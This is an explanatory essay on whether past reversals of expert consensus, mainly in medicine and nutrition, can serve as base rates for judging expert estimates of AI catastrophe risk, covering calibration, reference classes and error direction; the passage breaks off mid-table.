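# Expert consensus reversals as base rates for AI risk forecasts

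## What is a consensus reversal, and how could it bear on AI risk?

Experts sometimes agree on something and turn out to be wrong. For decades, doctors and baby-care manuals widely advised parents to put infants to sleep on their fronts. Researchers then linked that position to sudden infant death, and doctors now tell parents to put babies on their backs. An expert consensus is a claim or practice that most qualified people in a field accept at a given time. A consensus reversal, like this one, happens when the field later rejects that claim or practice on better evidence.

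Reversals matter to the dispute over AI risk. Some researchers who build AI systems think the technology could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and in the main surveys the median researcher puts the chance at about 5%. Others in the field think the worry is misplaced. Most people can't check the technical arguments, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who make them, and one obvious way is to look at how experts have done before. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) included track records among five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival authorities.

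### The argument in its simplest form

The reasoning from past reversals to AI needs only a few steps:

1. Experts have agreed on many things in the past, and some share of those things proved wrong.
2. What AI experts believe about the danger of AI is one more belief of that sort.
3. So people should trust it less, by roughly that share.

One well-known candidate for the share comes from medicine, where about 40% of the journal articles that tested an established practice reversed it, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of Established Medical Practice Common*. Someone who took that figure at face value would reduce their confidence in whatever AI researchers believe by two fifths.

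*Think Critically About the Wisdom of Experts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says that new analysis discredits some expert's certainty almost daily, with foolproof diets becoming jokes and despised management practices coming back into favour. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2013) makes a formal case for doubting experts in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*. He argues that an expert's word is weak evidence because it would be good evidence only if it made a claim significantly more likely to be true, and research on expertise shows that it doesn't. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that gets the time right 55% of the time, and concludes that confidence in experts should be proportional to their accuracy.

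Mizrahi's argument, though, is only about believing something because an individual expert says it. He explicitly sets aside cases where the reason for belief is that most experts agree. A consensus could be much more reliable than its average member, or hardly more reliable if the members all learned the same mistake from the same teachers. So the track record of individual experts isn't enough to establish how reliable consensuses are.

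### Base rates, reference classes, calibration and discounts

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If a commuter's train ran late on 20 of the last 100 mornings, the commuter can start from a 20% chance of a late train tomorrow, then adjust for conditions such as snow.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. The commuter used all mornings, but could have used only winter mornings or only mornings with snow, and each choice would have given a different base rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. An insurer might estimate a driver's accident risk from the record of all drivers in the same city, then narrow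 the class by the driver's age or type of car. They add that no class is uniquely correct, and that in practice analysts choose one by intuition. For the argument about AI, the class might be medical practices, scientific theories, or past warnings about new machines.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events occur. The statistician A. P. Dawid defines it using rain forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other probabilities they state.

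Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a formula for how far a forecaster falls short of this:

C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² × n(p)/t

Here p is a probability that the forecaster uses, n(p) is the number of times the forecaster uses it, ρ(p) is the share of those times that the event happened, and t is the total number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on fifty days and an 80% chance on another fifty. It rains on ten of the first fifty days (20%) and on forty of the second fifty (80%). The first group adds (0.20 − 0.30)² × 0.5, or 0.005, to the score. The second adds nothing, so the total is 0.005, where zero is a perfect score.

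A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the probability every day would be well calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Forecasters also need resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't.

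Finally, a discount is a reduction in the weight someone gives to an expert judgment because experts have erred before. If a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks but the neighbours all waited ten, a homeowner discounts the promise by planning for a longer wait. Similarly, in its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias, Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, tells appraisers to explicitly adjust their estimates of a public project's cost, benefit and duration, using data from past or similar projects, and to allow for the project's unique features.

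### Recommendations, factual claims and probabilities

Experts make different kinds of statements, and being wrong means something different for each. "Use this treatment" is a recommendation. "This conjecture is true" is a factual claim (a conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved). "There is a 5% chance of this" is a probability estimate.

A recommendation fails when some alternative turns out to be as good or better. Doctors usually test this with a randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance so that the groups differ only in treatment. A medical reversal occurs when such a trial shows that an established practice is no better than what preceded it, or than doing less. Suppose surgeons routinely operate on a knee injury, and a trial then shows that patients who only do exercises recover just as well. The surgeons gave bad advice,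 though they may have been right about how the knee works and the operation may have harmed nobody. A recommendation also depends on a judgment about which benefits are worth which drawbacks, so it can be overturned even if every fact behind it is correct.

Factual claims are simpler. If mathematicians all believe that no whole number has some property, and someone finds one that does, their belief is false and its opposite is true.

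Foster and Vohra open their paper by asking whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was in error if it rains. A single wet day can't answer that. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a chance of roughly 30%. When Trump won, many commentators spoke of a massive failure of polling. Silver, in remarks that Big Think quotes, defended his model as a success because it had given Trump a pretty good chance when others gave him none. One election can't show whether Silver's 30% was right. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. To judge any other forecast, someone has to compare many forecasts by the same person or method with the outcomes.

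A forecast also needs to be a number. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, then told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". At a conference in June 2026, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, complained that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Nobody can score forecasts that vague, however many an expert makes. Tetlock thinks prominent experts have little reason to be more exact, since they can lose status if a clear number turns out to be wrong.

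The simple argument is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because its first step is about recommendations and factual claims, while the best-known expert judgment on the subject is a probability. It is unclear what it would mean to reverse a 5% chance, since neither 95% nor zero is its opposite. Experts might later revise the figure to 1% or 40% as they learn more, but a revision wouldn't show that the old figure was a bad reading of the old evidence. A century without a catastrophe wouldn't show that either, because a 5% estimate already implies that this outcome is likely.

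People can correct a forecaster's probabilities if they have a long enough record of earlier forecasts and outcomes. Dawid describes a common suggestion that if it has rained on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster said 30%, a listener might do best to treat "30%" as 20%. If it had rained on 45% of those days, the listener should raise the figure to 45% instead. Weather forecasters build up such a record because they issue a forecast every day and learn the outcome by the next morning, but nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about human extinction.

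The AI debate also contains statements of the other kinds. A call to pause AI research is a recommendation. "Superhuman AI is impossible" is a factual claim, which a single working system would refute. A record of medical reversals may be relevant to the recommendation but not very relevant to the factual claim, and it is only indirectly relevant to a 5% estimate.

### An argument for dismissing either side

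People use past expert error against warnings about AI and also against reassurance about it.

The economist Tyler Cowen did the first in a 2023 column in the Star Tribune. He wrote that public health experts often had the dominant voice during the Covid pandemic, and that America botched testing, kept schools closed too long and did more economic damage than necessary. He feared that people would now repeat the mistake by trusting the wrong experts on AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google and was warning about the technology. Cowen objects partly to experts' track records and partly to their fields, since he doubts that computer scientists are experts in how whole societies absorb a technology. But the Covid errors he lists are bad policies and poor execution. They show that specialists can weigh trade-offs badly, which is a reason to be careful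 about a call to pause AI research. They are much weaker evidence that Hinton has misjudged how dangerous the technology is.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote, "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." His examples went back to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. These are examples of public fear rather than expert consensus, so they are a poor guide to how often engineers' warnings about their own machines come true.

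In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Etzioni in order to disagree with him. Russell also criticizes other experts who offer reassurance, including a panel of AI researchers who had declared superhuman robots probably impossible. He compares them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He mostly criticizes their reasoning, not their record of past predictions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a review of Russell's book on the subject, argues from experts' record, half in jest, by citing the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong.

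So the fact that experts are sometimes wrong supports neither side. Someone who discounts Hinton's warnings because experts have been wrong before must also discount his colleagues' reassurances, unless there is another reason to think one group is wrong more often. The split among these experts also raises a problem for the second step of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think the danger is extreme, treat the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field in "But experts don't all agree about the risks!", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, there may be no consensus about AI risk to reverse.

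### What a reader needs to know to judge it

The British Treasury's rule for building projects shows what a sound discount requires. The Treasury can count how often past estimates missed and by how much, and it knows they were usually too optimistic. It also has finished projects that resemble the new one, so when it distrusts an appraiser's figure, it can use what similar projects cost instead. Each of these kinds of information is much harder to get for AI.

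An estimate of how often experts err needs a denominator. The 40% figure is a share of the articles that tested a medical practice, not of everything doctors do, let alone everything experts believe.

The direction of experts' past errors matters as much as their frequency. If experts on new technology have usually been too alarmed, we should lower their estimates of danger, and if they have usually been too relaxed, we should raise them. If they have erred in both directions about equally, we have reason to rely on their estimates less, but no reason to raise or lower them. Clarke's law describes the direction of experts' errors about what is possible, but it doesn't cover harm, which a scientist can misjudge even after correctly predicting that a machine will work.

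It is also unclear whether the past cases resemble AI at all. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill with elections doesn't carry over to aliens. They use the example to show that a good forecasting record doesn't qualify someone to estimate extinction risk from AI. But if success elsewhere doesn't transfer, it isn't obvious why failure elsewhere should. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates for a different reason. They argue that neither past frequencies nor a tested theory supports the numbers, and that would be a problem even if experts had never been wrong.

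The fallback probability is the probability someone would assign to an event after setting aside an expert's judgment about it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and a listener decides to ignore the forecast. In a city where it rains on half the days of the year, the listener's estimate rises to 50%. In a desert, it falls almost to zero. The listener distrusts the forecaster equally in both places, but the estimates move in opposite directions because the fallback probabilities differ.

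Mizrahi thinks people can often rely on something better than expert judgment. He gives the example of a hospital whose emergency doctors diagnosed chest pain more accurately when they followed a fixed step-by-step procedure. Nobody has a tested procedure of that kind for predicting AI catastrophe. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a physician's reading of a scan deserves more weight than an eight-year-old's, but that their predictions of an apocalypse may deserve equal weight. Even if that is correct, it doesn't tell us what probability to use instead. One person might start from the fact that no machine has ever killed millions of people, an argument Russell lists among those that hardly merit refutation. Another might start, as Russell does, from the chimpanzees and other species that survive only because humans let them. If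 both gave the AI researchers' 5% estimate the same reduced weight, the first would end up below 5% and the second above it.

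## How often is established medical practice reversed?

The 40% figure comes from *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), which reviewed every original article the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 through 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 dealt with a medical practice, such as a drug, an operation or a screening test. Most of these examined something new, but 363 tested established practices. Of those 363, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

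Some of the practices were nearly universal. A surgeon who discussed the results for Science-Based Medicine, a blog about medical evidence, recalled that in the 1990s every patient with acute lung injury got a catheter in the pulmonary artery, which carries blood from the heart to the lungs. Researchers later found that patients with the catheters had more complications and no better outcomes. Oncologists used to give some women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. They stopped almost immediately after a 2003 study found no gain in survival.

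The epidemiologist John Ioannidis told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had adopted many such practices long ago on weak evidence or none. Good tests of those practices came only after the consensus had formed, sometimes decades later.

Prasad and others repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019), which covered JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017. It included only randomised trials, whereas about a quarter of the reversals in the earlier study came from weaker kinds of research. They found 3,017 trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested novel practices, which doctors used only inside trials, and 1,644 tested established ones. Among the trials of established practices, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results, and the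 other 415 were apparent reversals.

For each of the 415 apparent reversals, the team looked for a systematic review, a paper that gathers all the good studies of a treatment. Reviews contradicted 19, so the team dropped those and kept 396. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 (53%) and were inconclusive for 109. The team found no review for the other 78.

### One count, several percentages

The same 396 reversals can look rare or common, depending on the denominator:

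| Share of... | Number | All 396 reversals | The 209 that reviews confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all original articles in the three journals | 7,036 | 6% | 3% |
| all randomised trials of a medical practice | 3,017 | 13% | 7% |
| trials of an established practice | 1,644 | 24% | 13% |

These percentages are all correct, but they measure different things. The 6% is the share of the journals' articles that reported a reversal, so it would fall if the editors published more laboratory research, even if doctors were wrong just as often. The 24% is the share of trials of established practices that found a reversal, so it is the one to compare with the 40% from the earlier study. Including the 19 apparent reversals that the team dropped would raise the 24% only to 25%, so they explain almost none of the gap. The two studies covered different journals and years and sorted articles by different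 rules, so there is no single reversal rate even for established practices that were tested.

The count also depends on how the researchers defined a reversal. A practice could qualify if a trial failed to show that it was statistically better than doing less, which is weaker than showing that it is useless. One of the 396 reversals concerns yearly mammograms for women in their forties. The American Cancer Society used to recommend that women this age have a mammogram every one to two years. In a trial of 160,921 women, those assigned to yearly mammograms had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer after almost eleven years. The result was compatible with anything from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, so the difference could have been due to chance. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also cite a review that considered overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, much more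 likely than any benefit from screening. That is a good reason to question the advice, but it has as much to do with weighing harms against benefits as with whether mammograms save lives.

The paper's peer reviewers asked whether the definition was too permissive, because some of the practices might never have been widely used. Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that each practice had to appear in guidelines or be in demonstrable use outside trials, but conceded that this could mean anything from some use to near total use. So the 396 include practices that were never an expert consensus. They also include repeats, such as coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart, which appears twice among the twenty examples the paper summarises because two trials found against it.

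### Why none of these is the chance that a practice is wrong

The reversal rate among practices tested in trials is likely to overstate the share of all established practices that would fail if tested, because researchers tend to run trials of treatments that someone already doubts. Nobody runs a randomized trial to find out whether surgeons should stop heavy bleeding, for example.

An invented example shows how much testing doubtful practices more often could raise the reversal rate. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 practices. Of these, 200 are doubtful, and half of the doubtful ones don't work. The other 800 have solid support, and only 5% of them don't work. That makes 100 + 40 = 140 practices that don't work, or 14% of the total. If researchers test 100 of the doubtful practices and 40 of the solid ones, they should find about 50 failures in the first group and 2 in the second, for a failure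 rate of 52 in 140, or 37%. A reversal rate close to the one in *A decade of reversal* could therefore occur even if only one in seven of all practices doesn't work.

The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can convert 40% into the right number. We also can't assume that every untested practice works, because a useless treatment that nobody tests never appears among the reversals. Ioannidis (2005) observes in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* that for most clinical questions, researchers never conduct a large trial.

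Leading journals also filter which studies appear. The surgeon at Science-Based Medicine noticed that 77% of the New England Journal's articles about new practices found them beneficial, compared with 38% of those about existing ones. This could reflect a preference for studies in which a new treatment works or a familiar one fails, since a trial that confirms existing practice is less interesting. The 2019 paper's peer reviewers had the opposite worry, that publication bias hides reversals. Both could be right, because a disappointing trial may be hard to publish in general, but editors at a top journal will want it if the treatment is famous enough.

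These rates are per test, not per year. The 2019 count covers fifteen years of two journals and seven years of a third. Estimating the chance that a practice is reversed in a given year would require knowing how many practices doctors followed during that period, including those no researcher studied, and neither study gives that number.

### Following claims forward in time

Another approach is to pick a set of medical claims first and then check whether later research supported them. Ioannidis took 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 with more than 1,000 citations each. In 45 of them, the researchers had concluded that a treatment worked. Later studies that were larger or better controlled contradicted 7 of the 45 (16%), found a much smaller, shorter or narrower benefit in another 7, and replicated 20 (44%). The remaining 11 (24%) had gone largely unchallenged. Excluding those 11 raises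 the contradicted share from 16% to 21%, so the rate again depends on the choice of denominator.

Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 studies that weren't randomised, but only 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Those nine trials were smaller, with a median of 624 participants against 2,165 for the rest. Ioannidis cautions that the later study isn't always the correct one, since the two may have involved different kinds of patients. He also cites a review of research on liver disease from 1945 to 1999, in which 60% of the conclusions were judged to be still true in 2000.

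Niven, McCormick and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care*, identified 158 intensive care practices that had been tested in a randomised trial, and found that researchers had tried to reproduce the result for only 66. Three of those attempts were still in progress. Of the other 63 practices, 35 (56%) had at least one later trial that was inconsistent with the original. The team classified each trial mainly by whether its main result was statistically significant, so a small shift in the numbers could change how a trial was classified. But the average effect on the main outcome also fell, from 16.0 percentage points in the original trials to 8.4 in the repeats.

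Both studies measure how well individual research results hold up. A striking result from one hospital may never become a consensus, and doctors who wait for a second trial before changing their practice will be wrong less often than the first trials are.

Guidelines suit this comparison better, because committees of specialists write them to state what the field recommends. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 11 American guidelines on heart disease from 1998 to 2007 and listed all 619 recommendations in the strongest class, which say doctors should perform a treatment or procedure. They then checked each one against the next version of the same guideline. The committees had kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%).

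This design avoids much of the selection problem because it includes recommendations whether or not anyone retested them. That makes 9% per revision a better starting point than 40% per test for estimating how often confident medical advice fails to last. Counting dropped recommendations as reversals could raise the figure to as much as 20%, although a committee may drop advice because it has become obsolete or too obvious to mention. The figure could also be too low, because a committee can keep a mistaken recommendation for years if nobody checks it. Guidelines also varied widely, with one keeping 94.1% of its strongest recommendations and another only 15.4%.

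Here too, the committees were more likely to keep recommendations with stronger evidence. Among the 448 recommendations with a known grade of evidence, they kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). Strong evidence is still scarce in parts of cardiology. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* reports that, in guidelines from 2013 to 2024, only 3% to 9% of recommendations in the weakest areas, which include heart rhythm disorders and valve disease, had the top grade of evidence.

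More recent reversal counts cover single specialties. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* reports 52 reversals in six journals from 2015 to 2019. Li, Javidan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, plan to check how often later trials of heart and blood vessel operations agree with the first ones. They published their protocol in October 2026, before starting their search for trials, and expect to submit the results by summer 2027.

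### The direction of the errors

Most medical reversals involve a treatment that doctors believed would help but that turned out not to. In a typical case, national guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more skin problems and other harm.

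This pattern is partly built into the definition. Someone who counts only the failures of established practices will mostly find overrated treatments, and will miss effective treatments that doctors wrongly rejected.

The intensive care study is more informative because Niven and colleagues recorded changes in both directions. Repeat trials moved the verdict on 24 practices, each in a single direction. Fourteen had seemed to work but then showed no benefit or did harm. Only four had seemed useless but then worked. No treatment that looked harmful in the first trial turned out to be beneficial. So medical researchers do seem to err towards optimism about treatments, by more than three to one in this small sample.

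Some reversals involve false alarms about harm. One in *A decade of reversal* concerns the belief that certain vaccinations could trigger relapses in people with multiple sclerosis, which two studies failed to support. Li and colleagues describe another, in which a pooled analysis of trials suggested that drug-coated devices for clogged arteries outside the heart raised the risk of death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning, and many doctors used the devices much less. A later analysis of data on individual patients found no effect on deaths, and the FDA withdrew the warning.

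Researchers have counted failed treatments more carefully than medical false alarms. The reversal studies are therefore a reason to be sceptical when experts promise that an intervention will work, including a proposed remedy for the dangers of AI. They are much weaker evidence of whether experts exaggerate dangers.

### The case of hormone therapy

Hormone therapy for menopause is among the best-known medical reversals, and it shows how hard it can be to say what experts reversed. Doctors began prescribing the hormones in the 1940s to delay age-related health problems. In the 1970s, researchers linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining. Doctors then added a second hormone to counter that risk, and women began taking the therapy again. By the 1990s, it was among the most commonly prescribed medicines.

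Many doctors also believed that hormone therapy protected the heart. The main evidence came from cohort studies, which follow people who chose their own treatment and compare their outcomes. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort study of 48,470 women, found 44% less coronary heart disease among those who took hormones. Millions of women were then encouraged to start the therapy, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine*. A small randomised trial in 1995 seemed to support the idea. Hormones improved cholesterol and other signs of heart risk, but the trial didn't show that they prevented heart attacks. The first serious setback came in 1998, when a trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no protection.

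In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women in the United States, reported that women who took oestrogen and a progestin had 29% more coronary events than women who took a placebo, or about seven extra events a year for every 10,000 women. The trial also found more strokes and more breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply. Women who chose hormones in the cohort studies had probably already been healthier or better off. They had also usually started around menopause, while the average woman in the trial was 63.

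In 2003 the FDA put boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on oestrogen products for menopause. The warnings covered low-dose vaginal products as well as the pills the researchers had studied. Many specialists came to think the warnings went too far, since vaginal products release very little hormone into the blood and younger women seemed to face lower risks than the trial's average participant.

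The FDA announced in November 2025 that it would remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia, while keeping one about cancer of the womb lining on some oestrogen-only products. Critics objected to the process. The FDA had held a meeting in July with experts it had chosen, many of them supporters of the treatment, instead of convening a formal advisory committee, which would have had to follow rules on public notice and conflicts of interest. Some critics supported the change for vaginal products but thought the evidence was weaker for pills and patches, which send hormones through the whole body. They also thought officials had claimed more long-term benefits than the trials supported.

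The clearest consensus reversal in this history came in 2002. Most doctors had accepted that hormones protected the heart, and a large randomised trial found that they didn't. This was also a medical reversal in the strict sense, because taking hormones to prevent heart disease proved no better than taking nothing. But the trial reversed only part of the practice, because many women take hormones to relieve hot flushes, and it didn't show that hormones fail to do that.

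The FDA added the boxed warnings in 2003 in response to that reversal. Their removal is harder to classify. No new trial had shown that hormones prevent heart disease, and a 2015 review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite found no effect on deaths from heart disease, stroke or cancer. For vaginal products, the removal largely brought the FDA into line with what many specialists already believed. Specialists still disagreed about pills and patches, so there was no settled consensus to reverse. Someone counting changes in official advice could record two reversals, one towards caution and one away from it, while someone counting only beliefs overturned by a randomised trial would record one.

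## Has nutrition advice been less reliable than the rest of medicine?

Dietary advice has a reputation for reversing itself, and at least one of its reversals was as clear as any in medicine. According to *Advice to feed babies peanuts early and often helped thousands of kids* (Aleccia, 2025), doctors for decades told parents to keep peanuts and other common allergens away from children until age 3. In 2015 Gideon Lack of King's College London and his colleagues published a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP). They recruited about 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy because of severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Some families fed their babies peanut products regularly, while the others avoided peanuts until the child was five. Eating peanuts early cut the risk of a peanut allergy by more than 80%.

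The old advice had little evidence behind it. Specialists reasoned that an infant's immune system was too immature to cope with common allergens, so waiting seemed safer. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to hold back peanuts until age 3 if allergies ran in the family. It withdrew that advice in 2008 because it could find no convincing evidence that waiting helped. The same year, Lack's group reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain, who rarely ate peanuts as babies, as among Jewish children in Israel, who often did. A comparison of two countries can't prove what caused the difference, but this one suggested that eating peanuts early helps prevent the allergy, as the trial found seven years later.

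New guidance followed LEAP within months. In 2017 a US panel recommended introducing peanuts early for all low-risk infants, and for high-risk infants if appropriate after an allergy test. Since 2021 the advice has been to start at four to six months without a test.

*Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025), a study in the journal Pediatrics, looked for the effect in ordinary families. It compared the medical records of 38,594 young children from before the 2015 guidance with those of 39,594 from after the 2017 guidance, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. The share with a diagnosed peanut allergy fell from 0.79% to 0.45%, or by about 3 children in every 1,000. The study identified allergies from diagnosis codes and prescriptions for adrenaline injectors, as Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies*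 (2025) explains, so a change in how doctors diagnose allergies could account for some of the drop. Surveys found that only about 29% of paediatricians followed the 2017 guidance, so a 43% fall seems large for the guidance alone to have caused. But LEAP had already shown that introducing peanuts early prevents allergies, and the records suggest that children outside the trial benefited too.

Unlike most medical reversals, this one followed a false alarm. Doctors overestimated the danger of giving babies peanuts, and avoiding peanuts caused some of the allergies they wanted to prevent.

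### Dietary fat and the 2026 guidelines

Advice on fat has changed more slowly, and the changes are harder to classify. In 1977 a US Senate committee urged Americans to get no more than 30% of their calories from fat and 10% from saturated fat, the kind common in meat, butter and cheese. It also proposed limiting cholesterol to 300 milligrams a day. The government's first Dietary Guidelines, in 1980, told people to avoid too much of all three, and later editions added similar numerical limits. The 1992 food pyramid put bread and cereals at the base and fats, oils and sweets at the tip, according to George Washington University's *The New Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025-2030* (2026).

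Later guidelines changed two of these three pieces of advice. The 2005 guidelines replaced the 30% ceiling on total fat with a range of 20% to 35%. The 2015 edition dropped the 300-milligram limit on cholesterol, though it still recommended eating as little cholesterol as possible. The 10% limit on saturated fat has been in every edition since 1990.

People who say experts were wrong about fat are partly right. In 2006 the Women's Health Initiative, which had also run the large hormone trial, reported that a low-fat diet hadn't significantly reduced heart disease, breast cancer or bowel cancer among nearly 49,000 women. That is strong evidence against telling everyone to cut total fat, but much weaker evidence about saturated fat, because the women were trying to eat less fat of every kind.

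In January 2026 the US government published new dietary guidelines with an upside-down pyramid that gives steak, butter and full-fat milk a prominent place, but kept the limit on saturated fat at 10% of calories. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* shows how hard it would be to follow both pieces of advice. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. The guidelines recommend three servings of dairy. A cup of whole milk, a serving of full-fat Greek yogurt and an ounce of cheddar contain 17 grams, and a tablespoon of butter adds another 7, which exceeds the limit before counting any meat.

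Most of the experts hadn't changed their minds, although this looks like another reversal. Every five years, an independent committee of nutrition researchers reviews the evidence for the government. This time, officials rejected the report that the committee's 20 members had worked on for two years. One of their main complaints was that the committee had considered health equity, meaning how diet and health differ between social groups. The officials commissioned a separate review from people they selected through a federal contracting process.

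Each side accuses the other of bias. Officials said committee members had conflicts of interest. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that promotes plant-based diets, says in a petition that eight of the replacement review's nine authors had taken money from food producers or their trade groups, including those for beef, dairy and pork. Some of the academic critics have a stake too. Stanford Medicine's *What the 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines Get Right* refers to the rejected report as "our work", and Harvard's article quotes another committee member. But the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the main professional body for American dietitians, also objected to the emphasis on butter, beef fat and full-fat dairy.

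Whoever has the authority to issue official advice can change it without most of the qualified people in the field changing their minds. Policy and expert consensus often change together, as they did with peanuts, when a trial persuaded specialists and new guidance followed. In 2026, however, the policy on full-fat dairy changed without a matching change among nutrition researchers. Anyone who counts reversals by comparing successive editions of the guidelines would wrongly count this as a reversal by experts, many of whom opposed the decision.

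### Do trials confirm what researchers find in cohort studies?

Two famous cases can't show how often dietary advice fails. Much of that advice rests on cohort studies, since few people would stick to an assigned diet for the decades that heart disease or cancer can take to develop. Trials of nutrients also lack a true placebo group because everyone already gets some of the nutrient from food, as the conference report *Nutrient reference value* points out. Still, researchers have run trials on many questions that cohort studies had already addressed, so the answers can be compared.

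In 2011, the statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr identified 12 articles on randomised trials that had tested 52 claims from observational studies, in which researchers only observe what people do. Young and Miller (2014), in *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?*, report that none of the 52 claims held up in the direction claimed. In five cases, the trial found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

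Vitamin C is an example of such a failure. Nine cohort studies with over 290,000 participants found about 25% less coronary heart disease among people who took supplements, according to *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, but a trial with 14,641 participants found no reduction. As with hormone therapy, the people who chose the supplements may have been healthier to begin with, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

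Young and Karr also blamed the way researchers analyse their data. Someone who tests enough foods against enough diseases will find some links by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than the tests that find nothing. Young and Miller add that a researcher with ten background factors can choose among 1,024 combinations of them to adjust for. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations reported in the abstracts of papers from the Nurses' Health Study, which had also linked hormones to healthier hearts. They found trials for only 19 associations, on breast cancer, heart disease and osteoporosis, and at most a quarter of those associations were close to the trial results.

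Zero out of 52 is still a poor estimate of how often dietary advice is wrong. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford describes Young and Karr's count as informal. The 52 claims came from only 12 articles, and many came from the same trials, so they weren't independent tests. They also weren't a random sample of dietary advice. An earlier list by Young (2007), in which 1 claim out of 20 had held up, mixed vitamins and low-fat diets with knee surgery, growth hormone and wound dressings.

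### Close agreement on average

Schwingshackl, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) made a more systematic comparison. They matched reviews of randomised trials on diet with reviews of cohort studies on similar questions and compared the size of the effects.

The team compared the two kinds of study using a ratio of risk ratios. A risk ratio is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. If 9% of people who eat nuts develop heart disease and 10% of other people do, the risk ratio is 0.90. The team divided the risk ratio from the trials by the one from the cohort studies. If the trials gave 0.95 and the cohort studies gave 0.90, the result would be about 1.06. Exact agreement gives 1. For a food that seems protective, a number above 1 means the trials found less benefit than the cohort studies.

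Members of the same group repeated the exercise twice. Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, used only reviews that covered both kinds of study. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched single trials with single cohort studies. These are the main results for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a death or a diagnosis:

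| Comparison | Pairs | Average ratio | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2021 | 71 | 1.09 | 0.81 to 1.46 |
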